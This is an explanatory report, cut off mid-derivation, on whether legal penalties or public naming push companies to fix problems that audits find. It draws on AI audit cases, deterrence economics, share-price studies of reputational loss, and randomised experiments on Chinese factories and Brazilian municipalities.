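# Legal Enforcement and Public Naming as Drivers of Change After Audits

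## Audits, remediation and the two kinds of pressure

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against a stated standard, by someone other than the team that built or runs it. Accountants audit company books, and inspectors audit nursing homes and food plants. Researchers, journalists, consultants and government bodies have recently begun to audit artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, sets welfare benefits or recognises faces. Findings are the specific faults or breaches that the auditor reports. Remediation is what the audited party changes in response to a finding, not what it says or promises.

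The audited company usually decides whether to remedy what an audit finds. It may have commercial reasons not to, since repairs cost money, delay products and sometimes remove a feature that earns revenue. Outsiders can put pressure on the company in two ways. Enforcement backing is a legal consequence, such as a fine or a court order, that someone can impose if the company does not remedy the finding. Public naming means publishing the finding and identifying the party responsible. It works through reputational pressure, which is the harm a company expects from customers, workers, investors or the public once they know.

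How legal enforcement and public naming compare matters to lawmakers because audit requirements are spreading. The European Union's Digital Services Act and a New York City law on hiring software both require some form of independent audit, as Birhane, Steed and colleagues note in *AI auditing* (2024). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose regular audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone who drafts such a requirement has to decide whether, after a bad report, a regulator can punish the company, the public can read the findings, or both.

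### Who audits, and at whose request

Researchers disagree about how much an examination must involve before it counts as an audit. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of search engines, advertising systems and other public-facing algorithms. He counts any empirical study that investigates such a system for potentially problematic behaviour. A researcher can do this from outside and without permission, for instance by writing programs that pose as users and recording what the system shows them. Brundage and colleagues want far more demanding audits for frontier AI. Their auditors would have deep access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims, evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, and recommend remediation in a written report. A test from outside can show that a product fails, but often not why, whereas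 an auditor who has seen the training records may be able to say how to fix it. This report counts both as audits, so long as the examiner is separate from the team that built the system and judges it against some stated expectation.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner examines it, usually to check that the company is keeping to the contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an ostensibly independent body, which may be a public agency or a private firm. The term "third-party" can mislead, because the company often picks the auditor, pays it and decides what it may see. Raji and colleagues argue that if little has to happen after the audit either, it may work no differently from a company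 checking itself. Birhane and colleagues therefore class any auditor with a contractual tie to the target as internal, and academics, journalists and campaigners without one as external.

Neither external nor internal auditors control what a company does with their findings. External auditors can publish what they like, but a company can ignore them, dispute their methods or threaten them with legal action. Internal auditors see more, and see it earlier, but they may fail to persuade the managers who would have to act. Commissioning an audit may also do little by itself to resolve concerns. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit some of its assessments and defined the scope itself. It announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had filed a complaint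 with the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Birhane and colleagues, who collected 341 academic audit studies as well as examples from journalism, government and consulting, concluded that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors hoped for. They also warn that the effects of academic audits often appear slowly and are hard to trace, so the share that succeed may be higher than it appears.

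Some findings lead to repairs without obvious pressure. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested AI models before release and identified safety issues that the developers then addressed. This is unsurprising when the company also wants the flaw fixed, for example because it would be embarrassing at launch. Outside pressure matters more when the repair would require the company to give up something it wants to keep. Even Brundage and colleagues, who are optimistic about auditing, write that companies need strong incentives to comply with the standards auditors apply.

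### Four responses to a finding

A company that receives an audit finding may issue a statement, change a policy, change the system, or reduce the harm in a measurable and lasting way. People often call all four "impact", but they differ greatly in how much they burden the company and how much they help anyone harmed.

Public statements are the easiest response to make. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, and found statements of every kind. When an Instagram user reported that a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association had given her harmful advice, an official of the association accused her of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted it after other users protested. By contrast, when users began to test whether Twitter's image-cropping algorithm was racially biased,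 the company said at once that it was prioritising work on the problem. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021), a study of audits by ordinary users, argues that official acknowledgement gives a complaint legitimacy and that swift redress can follow. It does not always follow, however, as repeat audits found Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminating after the company had said this would stop.

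A policy change alters the rules for using a system but may leave the system itself unchanged. Google, for example, tightened its rules on the personal data that loan apps in its Play Store may collect. Some companies suspended sales of facial recognition after critical audits, which was also a policy change because the software still existed.

In a system change, the company repairs, replaces or withdraws the product. Epic made a model that several hundred American hospitals used to predict sepsis. After independent investigators found flaws in it, Epic released a new version with different inputs and a different prediction target, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. Twitter eventually stopped using its image-cropping algorithm. It also published the code and ran a contest for outsiders to find biases in it, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts.

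Most studies do too little to show whether a change of this kind reduces harm. Showing this requires measuring the harm in the same way before and after the change, checking later whether the improvement has lasted, and looking beyond the auditor's original test. That last step matters because companies may improve only what they expect auditors to check. *Saving Face* (2020), a study of facial analysis audits, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest disparities on gender classification, the task on which earlier audits had publicly tested them.

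Withdrawing a system also does little for the people it has already harmed. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues followed, the owners did not revisit past decisions. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody reviewed the rejected CVs or reopened the closed child welfare investigations. Exam boards in the United Kingdom were an exception. They rescinded every grade that an algorithm had assigned in 2020 and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. In Arkansas, where an algorithm had cut disabled people's hours of home care, a settlement required the state to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing.

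In the following sections, each study is judged by which of the four responses it measured, because an organization can apologize publicly without changing its product, or update its software without reducing the number of people harmed.

### Forms of enforcement backing and public naming

The legal consequences and the kinds of publicity come from different hands. The table sets out the main forms of each.

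| Form | Who can impose or issue it | Where its force comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory fine | A regulator or court acting under a particular law | The state can collect the money |
| Consent decree | A court, which turns a settlement between the parties into its own order | The court can punish a breach |
| Private settlement | The company and whoever sued it or threatened to sue, by agreement | The other side can sue over a breach |
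| Licence condition | The agency that grants permission to operate or sell | The agency can suspend or withdraw the permission |
| Binding contract | A customer, an insurer or a government buyer, by agreement with the company | The other party can withhold payment, claim damages or leave |
| Academic paper | Researchers | Other experts can check the method, and reporters and officials can cite it |
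| Press report | Journalists and their editors | It reaches a wide public, including politicians |
| Scorecard | A campaign group, research body or regulator that grades several companies | Readers can compare a company with its rivals |
| Regulator's press release | The agency that investigated | It carries official authority and often accompanies a sanction |

Not all government auditors have enforcement powers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection, audits organisations and can fine them. It fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes influential guidance on managing AI risk but cannot make anyone follow it.

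The legal forms also differ in whether they govern a company's future conduct. A fine penalises a past breach, and a company can pay it and change very little. A consent decree, settlement or licence condition can specify what the company must do from now on and provide for an independent reviewer to check that it does. But a settlement is binding only if the company agrees to it, so the company has a say in how demanding the terms are.

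Legal action tends to be slow and expensive for those who bring it. The lawyers who challenged an algorithm that cut home care budgets in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before reaching a settlement. A newspaper story or a conference paper can appear much sooner, though an author who names a company may face a legal threat.

### Four combinations, and why real cases mix them

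Suppose an auditor finds that a vendor's loan-scoring software rejects older applicants more often than equally creditworthy younger ones. The vendor could then be in any of four positions, depending on whether a legal consequence follows and whether the public hears of the finding.

| | Publicity | No publicity |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal consequence** | A regulator fines the vendor and announces the fine, with the vendor's name. | A bank that buys the software withholds payment under its contract until the vendor fixes the fault, and both sides keep the dispute confidential. |
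| **No legal consequence** | University researchers publish the finding and name the vendor, in a country where no law covers the fault. | A consultant whom the vendor hired reports the fault to its managers, who file the report away. |

Most real cases do not fall neatly into these cells, which makes the two pressures hard to compare. Regulators usually announce their fines, so a company that improves after a fine has faced a financial penalty and bad publicity at about the same time, and nobody can tell from that case alone which one prompted the change.

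Publicity often carries a legal or political threat. Oregon's Department of Human Services decided to halt its pilot of an algorithm for predicting child maltreatment after four years, two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about the tool. US senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department immediately after the story to ask about racial bias, so the press report may not have been the only pressure. HireVue's changes followed a complaint that was both a public accusation and a request for an investigation. Press investigations also helped bring about the 2022 settlement between the US Department of Justice and Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing advertisements.

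Some laws deliberately combine legal enforcement with public naming. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, a public board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. The Act gives a firm 12 months to remedy the deficiencies the board finds. The board agrees not to publish them if the firm meets that deadline, so public naming is the penalty for missing it.

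Cases with a legal consequence but no publicity are the hardest to study because confidential settlements and contract disputes leave few public records. Researchers who rely on those records may therefore underestimate the effect of private legal pressure.

### Counterfactuals and the selection problem

A fine caused a repair if the company would not have made the repair without it, or would have made it later. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the fine (the counterfactual), so researchers have to estimate it, usually from similar companies that were not fined. Suppose the loan-scoring vendor's gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants falls from 20 percentage points to 8 in the year after the regulator fines it. If the gap at comparable vendors that were not fined fell from 20 points to 12 over the same year, perhaps because better data had come on the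 market, then the fine explains only about 4 points of the fined vendor's 12-point drop. This estimate assumes that the fine did not affect the other vendors. If some of them fixed their software for fear of being fined next, an effect known as general deterrence, the fine achieved more than the comparison suggests.

The companies in such comparisons usually differ from the start, because those that get sued are not a random sample. Lawyers prefer cases they can win and defendants who can pay. Regulators with few staff cannot examine everyone, and Raji and colleagues observe that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a sign of risk. Complaints do not reliably show where problems are, since residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for instance, are less likely to report problems to city hotlines. This selection can bias the comparison in either direction. Legal action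 will look less effective than it is if regulators pursue the most stubborn offenders, and more effective if they choose cases with overwhelming evidence and a problem that is simple to fix.

The cases that Johnson and colleagues studied do not establish that publicity works faster than law. Of their 40 algorithms, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place, most of them by the owner's own choice. Every abandonment that courts or agencies enforced under existing law took much longer, in some cases several years. But owners who gave way early never needed a court order, and the cases that ended in enforcement include some, like the one in Arkansas, in which officials had resisted critics from the start. The comparison is therefore largely between cooperative and uncooperative owners. Publicity alone had already failed in the hard cases, and the comparison cannot show how quickly the cooperative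 owners would have obeyed a court.

A collection of well-known cases will also contain too many public fights and too few quiet repairs. Johnson and colleagues chose their cases partly for the amount of public documentation, and they acknowledge that owners may have had reasons they never disclosed, such as pressure from shareholders. *Can AI be Auditable?* notes that a thorough audit before release often leads the company to correct the fault before the public learns of it, so good outcomes are harder to find than scandals. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty if they can randomly assign publicity or penalties to companies.

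## When theory says a company will fix what an audit finds

Economists have a standard way of predicting when punishment changes behaviour. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A company that has received an audit finding faces a similar choice. It should repair the fault when the repair costs less than the losses it expects from leaving the fault alone:

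C < q × F + r × R

C is the cost of the repair, including any revenue the company gives up. F is a legal penalty, and q is the chance that a company that does nothing will have to pay it. R is the reputational loss, and r is the chance that publicity causes it.

Losses give a company a reason to make a repair only if the repair would prevent or reduce them. If a newspaper will run the story whatever the company does, or a regulator will fine the company for past conduct anyway, the resulting losses count only to the extent that a repair would soften the story or reduce the fine.

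### An example with numbers

Suppose it would cost the invented vendor $2 million to repair its loan-scoring software, which rejects older applicants too often. The table applies the formula to three situations.

| Situation | Expected penalty (q × F) | Expected loss from publicity (r × R) | Total | Does the repair pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks that buy the software would leave over the fault, but no law covers it | None | 50% × $10m = $5m | $5m | Yes, because of publicity |
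| Few banks would leave, but a regulator inspects often | 40% × $6m = $2.4m | 50% × $1m = $0.5m | $2.9m | Yes, because of the fine |
| Few banks would leave, outsiders can hardly detect the fault, and the regulator almost never inspects | 0.5% × $100m = $0.5m | 5% × $1m = $0.05m | $0.55m | No |

The $100 million fine does not make the repair worthwhile, even though it is more than sixteen times the $6 million fine that does. To change that, the legislature would have to raise the fine above $390 million, or the regulator would have to raise the chance of imposing it from 0.5% to about 2%. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so beyond some point a higher fine adds no deterrence. This limits Becker's reasoning, which seems to favour the larger fine because inspectors cost money and a higher number in a statute costs almost nothing. The same limit applies to proposals to fine frontier AI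 developers.

The two pressures can also work together when neither is enough alone. If the regulator that inspects often could fine the vendor only $4 million, the expected penalty would be $1.6 million, which is less than the cost of the repair. The $0.5 million expected loss from publicity would bring the total to $2.1 million, which is more than the repair would cost.

The formula treats the company as a single decision-maker who knows all the numbers. Real managers have to guess q and r, and a manager who expects to leave before the penalty arrives may ignore it. An audit can also raise q if a regulator or a court can obtain the written report, because the company can no longer plausibly claim ignorance.

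Fines alone do not seem to explain how companies behave. Lanoie, Laplante and Roy (1997), in *Can Capital Markets Create Incentives for Pollution Control?*, noted that fines for pollution were usually small compared with the cost of preventing it. In British Columbia, 116 convictions over six months brought an average fine of less than $2,000. Yet compliance in developed countries was generally high, so Lanoie and colleagues inferred that companies must have other reasons to comply, including pressure from investors, consumers and local communities.

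### How researchers estimate reputational losses

Most estimates of R come from share prices. Researchers predict how a company's shares would have moved on the day bad news arrived, based on how they have usually moved with the market, and measure how much further they actually fell. They subtract the legal penalties from that extra fall and treat the rest as the reputational loss, which is what investors expect the company to lose through lower sales or higher financing costs.

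The largest estimates concern accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, collected the 585 actions that US federal authorities began against companies for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. They added up the abnormal fall in each company's share price on every day when news of its case came out. The 384 companies with enough data lost an average of 38% of their value, and $152.5 billion in total.

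Part of that loss only corrected an inflated share price. Suppose investors value a company at 1.5 times the assets on its books, and its managers overstate those assets by $10. Its market value rises by $15, then falls by the same amount when the truth comes out, even if nobody thinks worse of the company. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that this correction accounted for about a quarter of the total loss, and fines and shareholder lawsuits for about 9%. They attributed the remaining two-thirds, $101.5 billion, to damaged reputation. That is about 7.5 times all the legal penalties and about 20 times the regulators' fines alone.

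The method has an obvious weakness, because it includes any unmeasured cost in the reputational loss. American cases also unfold over years, with separate announcements of the investigation, charges and settlement, so it is hard to tell what investors knew at any given time.

A cleaner measurement was once possible in Britain because, until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority usually announced nothing until it had finished a case, then published the offence and the payment together. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with 341 enforcement announcements by the Authority and the London Stock Exchange. They kept the 40 that concerned listed companies, were new to the market, stated the full payment and did not coincide with other important news about the company.

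Over the three days around the announcement, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% after adjusting for market movements. Fines came to 0.15% of company value and compensation to 0.12%, leaving a reputational loss of 1.41%, about nine times the fine and about five times the fine and compensation together. The paper's conclusion gives a ratio of nine for fines and compensation combined, which does not match its figures. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, the average fall shrank to 0.92% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero on one of their two tests.

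Polluters seem to suffer much less reputational damage. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but by amounts similar to their legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the paper covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, 148 of them with documented fines. First reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average, but once the researchers allowed for legal penalties, they could not distinguish the reputational loss from zero. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced this result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either.

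### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

One explanation for the difference is that customers and investors can punish a company by dealing with it less. A saver who learns that a bank sold her an unsuitable product can move her money, and a lender who learns that a company's accounts were false can charge it more interest. People who live downstream of a factory often buy nothing from it, so they have no business to withdraw.

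Armour and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing their 40 cases into two groups. In 26 cases, the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products, and the average reputational loss was 2.31% of the company's value. In the other 14, the victims were outsiders, as when a bank had weak controls against money laundering. Those companies' shares did not fall on average, although their fines were somewhat larger relative to company value. Armour and colleagues also checked whether investors were only reacting to the expected end of a profitable practice. In the 26 customer and investor cases, the reputational loss was no larger where the misconduct had clearly raised profits.

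But fourteen cases is a small sample, and half of them were failures to report transactions. HSBC and UBS each paid £100,000 for such failures, whereas a Lloyds subsidiary that mis-sold mortgage products had to pay £140 million in compensation. Investors may have been unconcerned because the reporting offences were minor, rather than because the victims had no dealings with the companies.

Studies of pollution, which can seriously harm outsiders, support the same conclusion, although share prices do respond to it. Flammer (2013) examined environmental news about US listed companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that shares fell significantly when companies behaved irresponsibly. Hamilton, whose work Lanoie and colleagues review, studied 436 companies that appeared in the first US Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of chemical emissions, in 1989. Their shares fell by 0.2% to 0.3%, or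 $4.1 million on average, on the day of publication. The register imposed no fines, but investors may have expected lawsuits, tighter rules or clean-up costs. Share prices could therefore fall even if companies suffered little or no loss of reputation.

A company's concern for its reputation seems to protect customers and investors better than outsiders, though the evidence for this is weaker than the UK figures alone suggest. The people wrongly rejected by the loan-scoring vendor's software are outsiders in this sense, because the vendor's customers are banks. Publicity would push the vendor to act only if the banks minded, perhaps because they feared being sued themselves.

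In a research summary for Seattle University, Wehrly, a co-author of both environmental studies, explains that in the theory of optimal penalties, the expected total penalty should equal the harm to society. If damage to a company's reputation does little to penalize harm to outsiders, legal sanctions therefore have to make up the difference. A column on the UK study for VoxEU, an economics website, similarly concludes that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties.

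### What share prices cannot show about remediation

Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so they are a poor guide to whether it has fixed anything. In the fraud study, the cost of new monitoring and controls counts as part of the reputational loss. A company that spent heavily on fixing its accounting could therefore appear to have suffered more reputational damage than one that changed nothing. Lanoie and colleagues ended their paper by calling for research on whether publishing information affects polluters' environmental performance, not just their market value.

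The estimates also measure the loss when misconduct comes to light, but the formula requires only the part that a repair would avoid. Customers may forgive a company that fixes a fault quickly. If they leave anyway, a very large R gives the company a strong reason to hide the next fault but little reason to repair this one.

These studies also do not estimate r, because they include only offenders who were caught. Karpoff and colleagues had no count of the companies that falsified their books and escaped detection. Without that count, companies cannot use the huge losses in the fraud study to calculate the expected loss from committing fraud, and lawmakers cannot tell how much those losses deter it.

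The most serious problem is that publicity and legal action came together. In the UK sample, a regulator had established the offence and announced a penalty or formal censure. The same accusation from a university researcher might carry less weight with investors. The American fraud cases partly address this, since shares fell by about 25% on average on the day of the event that first drew attention to the company, usually the company's own disclosure. But all of those events later led to federal action, which investors may have expected. The sample contains no accusations that didn't lead to federal action.

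### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite explain how a fine can influence companies even when the regulator seldom imposes it. They propose that a regulator begin with advice and persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves to a warning, then a civil penalty, then prosecution, and finally suspends or withdraws its licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

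In the formula, q stays low while a company cooperates and rises steeply once it refuses. The company therefore takes even a polite letter seriously, because it knows what may follow. Persuasion also costs less than litigation. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that many managers want to obey the law anyway, and that they become less cooperative if officials treat them as criminals from the start.

Critics object that the approach depends on frequent contact and a believable threat. An agency that visits a company once in ten years has few chances to escalate, and few governments would close a bank that millions of people depend on. Starting gently can also be reckless where a single failure would be catastrophic.

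Defenders reply that the order of the steps is only a presumption, so an agency can start with a harsher step when the danger is grave. The middle steps also let it threaten something less drastic than closure. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see the regulator's information and be able to bring cases themselves, which would keep up the pressure if officials grew too friendly with the industry. These arguments answer the complaint about rigidity fairly well, but they do little where neither officials nor campaigners check often enough to notice that a company has ignored their advice.

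Some evidence from share prices fits the idea that publicity, like persuasion, is more effective when sanctions back it. Lanoie and colleagues compared two studies of environmental lawsuits. In the United States, Muoghalu, Robison and Glascock found that shareholders lost 1.2% when someone sued a company over hazardous waste, but had no significant loss when the case ended. In Canada, Lanoie and Laplante found no loss when a lawsuit began, but a loss of 1.65% to 2% when a court found the company guilty and fined it. Lanoie and colleagues suggest that American investors saw a lawsuit as a credible threat, while Canadian investors, used to more conciliatory authorities, waited for the verdict.

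The study also examined lists of polluters that British Columbia's environment ministry had published about every six months since 1990. It included between 7 and 13 companies from each of the first five lists, and as a group their share prices did not fall significantly after any list. Weak enforcement is one possible reason. But the lists did not rank companies and left out some offenders, and investors may already have known about the pollution. With so few companies, the analysis could also have missed a small effect. The comparison between the countries suggests that enforcement matters, but it does not separate the effect of enforcement from that of other differences between them.

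### Predictions for faults, time and other companies

For faults that outsiders can see, publicity should work best when the company's own customers care and can buy elsewhere. Lanoie and colleagues argue that rankings should reduce sales more than news about a single company, because a ranking shows buyers which rival to choose. When a fault is hidden, r is close to zero. A law alone does not solve this, as the $100 million fine in the example showed. Legal enforcement should work better than publicity here only if it gives somebody the right to enter the premises, demand records or test the system.

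Publicity should also lose its effect sooner than legal enforcement when a repair needs continuing expense, such as regular testing or extra staff, because the company has less reason to keep paying once reporters move on. A single burst of bad press can still produce a lasting repair if the company only has to rewrite its software, since it may never bother to change it back. In British Columbia, the two companies that appeared on all five lists lost 2% of their value the day after the second list and no significant amount after later ones, though two companies are very little evidence. The effect of a one-off fine may fade in the same way. A consent decree or licence condition with regular checks should work for as long as the checks continue, but companies may relapse when the checks end.

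The pressures should also differ in how they affect companies that nobody has named. Specific deterrence is the effect of a sanction or publicity on the company that receives it, while general deterrence is the effect on other companies. A fined company learns that q is higher than it thought, and its competitors may draw the same lesson if they answer to the same regulator and have similar faults. A newspaper exposé can persuade competitors that r is higher than they thought, but only if they expect someone to examine them next. If they regard the exposé as a one-off, they may just welcome the customers that the named company loses.

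General deterrence also works only if other companies hear about the sanction. A confidential settlement can deter the company that pays it but hardly anyone else, so regulators have reason to publicise their penalties, as the US workplace safety agency has done with press releases.

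## Randomised experiments on publicity and legal consequences

Random assignment removes the selection problem because companies chosen by lottery for publicity resemble, on average, those not chosen. The most relevant experiments involve factories, mayors and village road projects. None fully separates public naming from legal enforcement, but an experiment on Chinese factories comes close enough to show how the two interact.

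### Complaints about Chinese factories

Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) ran a nationwide experiment on 24,620 industrial plants in China, reported in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* The Chinese government requires its largest polluters to install sensors that record their emissions every hour, and provincial websites publish the readings alongside the legal limits. Local regulators could therefore see every violation, yet about a third of the monitored plants broke a limit at some point in 2019. The experiment tested whether a complaint makes a difference when the regulator already has the evidence, and whether it matters who can read the complaint.

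The researchers randomly assigned one-seventh of the plants to a control group, five-sevenths to private complaints and one-seventh to public complaints. Between 6 May and 31 December 2020, software searched the previous day's readings for violations. Graduate students who did not know which group a plant belonged to then removed false alarms, such as spikes after a plant had stopped production. If a plant in a complaint group had broken a limit, a volunteer complained about it, at most once a week per plant.

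Volunteers complained privately either to the local environmental regulator, through a direct message, a government website or a hotline, or to the company by telephone. Public complaints were posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter. Each post named the plant, the date and the pollutant, included a screenshot of the reading and tagged the regulator's official account. Public and private complaints used much the same wording. The volunteers filed 2,941 complaints in all.

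Public complaints worked much better than private ones. On an average day, 0.94% of plants in the control group broke a limit. Private complaints reduced that rate by about a quarter, and public complaints by more than 60%. Public complaints also cut the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' waste gas by 12.2% and chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in waste water, by 3.7%, although the evidence for the water result is weaker. Private complaints had only small effects on emissions, and these could be due to chance.

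These averages cover every plant in a group, including the large majority that never broke a limit and so never received a complaint. In their appendix, Buntaine and colleagues also estimate the effect on plants that did receive one. A public complaint lowered the chance of a violation on any later day by about 5.7 percentage points, and a private complaint by about 2.6.

Few studies of audits measure harm this well, because the same sensors recorded every plant's emissions before and during the experiment, whether or not anybody complained. The researchers looked for signs that companies had tampered with the sensors, such as missing hours or implausibly low readings, and found no increase. The volume of gas and water the plants released did not change either, so total emissions fell along with concentrations.

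However, the violations were unusually easy to fix. When the researchers accompanied inspectors on visits, they learned that almost all the large plants already owned the equipment they needed to comply, but companies sometimes switched it off to save energy. Plants that faced public complaints had only to turn it back on, which explains why their emissions were more often below 40% of the legal limit than just under it. The effect appeared within a couple of weeks and did not fade during the experiment. But the volunteers kept complaining about new violations throughout, so nobody knows whether the plants would have switched the equipment off again once the posts stopped.

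### Publicity that set enforcement in motion

The private complaints show the effect of telling a company, but not the public, that somebody has noticed its violation. The table gives the estimated effects by type of complaint, rounded to a tenth of a percentage point. The control group's rate was 0.9%.

| Complaint | Who received it | Fall in the daily chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message on Weibo | Regulator | 0.2 points |
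| Government website | Regulator | 0.1 points |
| Government hotline | Regulator | 0.2 points |
| Telephone call | Company | 0.1 points |
| Weibo post tagging the regulator | Regulator and public | 0.6 points |
| Weibo post without the tag | Public | Not tested |

The differences between the four private methods are small enough to be due to chance, and calling both the company and the hotline had no detectable extra effect. A private call to a company achieved little, as the deterrence formula predicts if the call changes neither the expected penalty nor the expected loss of reputation.

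No group of plants faced public naming without the regulator's involvement, so the experiment shows that publicity prompted enforcement but cannot show what publicity would do in place of enforcement. Even the untested version in the last row might not have answered this question, because Chinese regulators watch social media for signs of discontent and could have seen the posts anyway.

A second experiment within the first tested whether visibility affected the regulators. For a random half of the public posts, the researchers paid a promotion company to add about ten "likes" and "shares". Ordinary posts received fewer than one on average. Promotion raised the proportion of posts that regulators answered from about 16% to 22%, and the proportion they answered with proof of a site inspection by nearly two-thirds, from 7%. Plants whose first violation drew a promoted post later committed fewer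 violations than plants whose first post was not promoted, though this result is uncertain because it is based on only 337 plants.

Buntaine and colleagues attribute the response to regulators' concern for their careers. Officials told them that local politicians wanted growth and discouraged strict enforcement against important employers, but that a protest over pollution could end an official's career. A visible complaint therefore made strict enforcement the safer choice for officials. Consistent with this, public complaints reduced violations by about 1 percentage point where the head of the local environmental bureau was in the last three years of a five-year term, when promotion was nearer, and by about 0.3 points elsewhere. But the researchers did not randomise how far officials were into their terms, and plants under later-term officials had broken the limits more often beforehand,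 so those plants had more room to improve.

Concern about customers' reactions does not seem to explain the results. It should have made companies that produce finished goods respond more strongly than companies that supply other manufacturers, but there was no consistent sign of this. An industry code is a crude guide to how much a company depends on its public image, but the result fits share-price evidence that polluters suffer little reputational loss.

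Threats of publicity were less effective than actual publicity. In some of the private complaints, volunteers warned the regulator that they would contact the media or a higher level of government if nothing happened. Neither warning clearly increased replies or inspections. Regulators may have doubted that an anonymous citizen would follow through, or that a newspaper would be interested.

The reply rates complicate the explanation. Regulators answered 59% of the private complaints that volunteers sent without a threat, and supplied proof of an inspection in 21% of cases. Both figures are far higher than for public posts, even promoted ones. Buntaine and colleagues caution against such comparisons because the complaints had already changed which plants were still breaking the limits. A regulator may also inspect a factory without reporting it on Weibo. Even so, the experiment shows that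 visibility makes regulators work harder, but not that this extra work explains the whole advantage of public complaints. Some companies may have reacted to the posts before any inspector arrived.

The companies had reason to fear the penalties for a violation. After confirming a violation on site, a Chinese regulator first issues a warning and gives the company a month to improve. It can impose a large fine or close the plant only if a second inspection finds that the problem remains. Most of the companies could avoid these penalties by switching on equipment they already had.

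The researchers also tested whether complaints merely move inspectors from one factory to another, by putting 95% of plants in the complaint groups in some cities and 70% in others. Control plants did not pollute more in the 95% cities, and monitoring stations in those cities recorded about 3.5% less sulphur dioxide in the air, although that estimate is imprecise. Control plants did not clearly improve either, so the experiment offers little evidence of general deterrence, but it was a weak test because both kinds of city had plenty of complaints.

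Volunteers needed less than five minutes to file a complaint. Buntaine and colleagues calculate that complaining publicly about every violation in China would prevent about 51,000 violations a year if companies and regulators responded as they did in the experiment. They might not respond the same way, because officials who receive hundreds of such posts could learn that hardly any lead to a protest.

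### Random audits of Brazilian municipalities

The Brazilian government has in effect run an experiment on legal consequences. Since 2003 its anti-corruption agency has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spend a week or two checking accounts and inspecting building works and services. The agency then publishes its report online and sends it to prosecutors, the federal police and the local legislature. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

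Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities undergoing their first audit with municipalities that had been audited before. Because a lottery chose which municipalities to audit, the two groups were similar and had the same chance of selection, so any difference should reflect the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. An audit also increased the chance of later legal action (a police operation against corruption or the conviction of a mayor) by 20%.

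The second figure reflects a small absolute increase. In the 2016 working paper, Avis and colleagues report that 2.7% of unaudited municipalities faced legal action in a given year, and that an audit added about half a percentage point. The increase was concentrated in municipalities with their own judicial district. Elsewhere, audits barely changed the chance of legal action, presumably because prosecutors had no local court in which to use the report.

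Earlier audits reduced corruption but had no detectable effect on mismanagement, meaning procedural failings such as missing paperwork. The agency's auditors distinguish these from moderate and serious irregularities, such as cash withdrawn without receipts. One explanation is that a mayor can decide to steal less, whereas better record-keeping takes trained staff. Procedural failings were also unrelated to the chance of legal action, so mayors had less to fear from them.

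Publicity mattered for mayors who had not been audited. Each additional audit in a neighbouring municipality was associated with 7.5% less corruption in places with a local AM radio station and 10.4% less in places with local television. Places without local media showed no such effect. Municipalities with a radio station differ from those without one in other ways, but the pattern held after Avis and colleagues adjusted for income, education and urbanisation. This is evidence that general deterrence depends on news of an audit reaching other officials.

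### How the model separates voters from other pressures

An audit could reduce corruption because mayors fear losing votes, voters replace corrupt mayors with better ones, more honest candidates run, or mayors fear consequences other than losing an election. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model to estimate how much each explanation contributed. The model relies on a Brazilian rule that limits mayors to two consecutive terms, so second-term mayors cannot run for re-election.

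In the model, a mayor chooses how much effort, e, to put into stealing. Each extra unit of effort brings in one unit of money, but it also raises the expected cost of exposure, which is e²/2γ. The quantity γ (gamma) measures how easy stealing is once the mayor takes that cost into account, so a heavier punishment means a lower γ. A second-term mayor goes on stealing until one more unit costs as much as it brings in, which happens when:

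e₂ = γ

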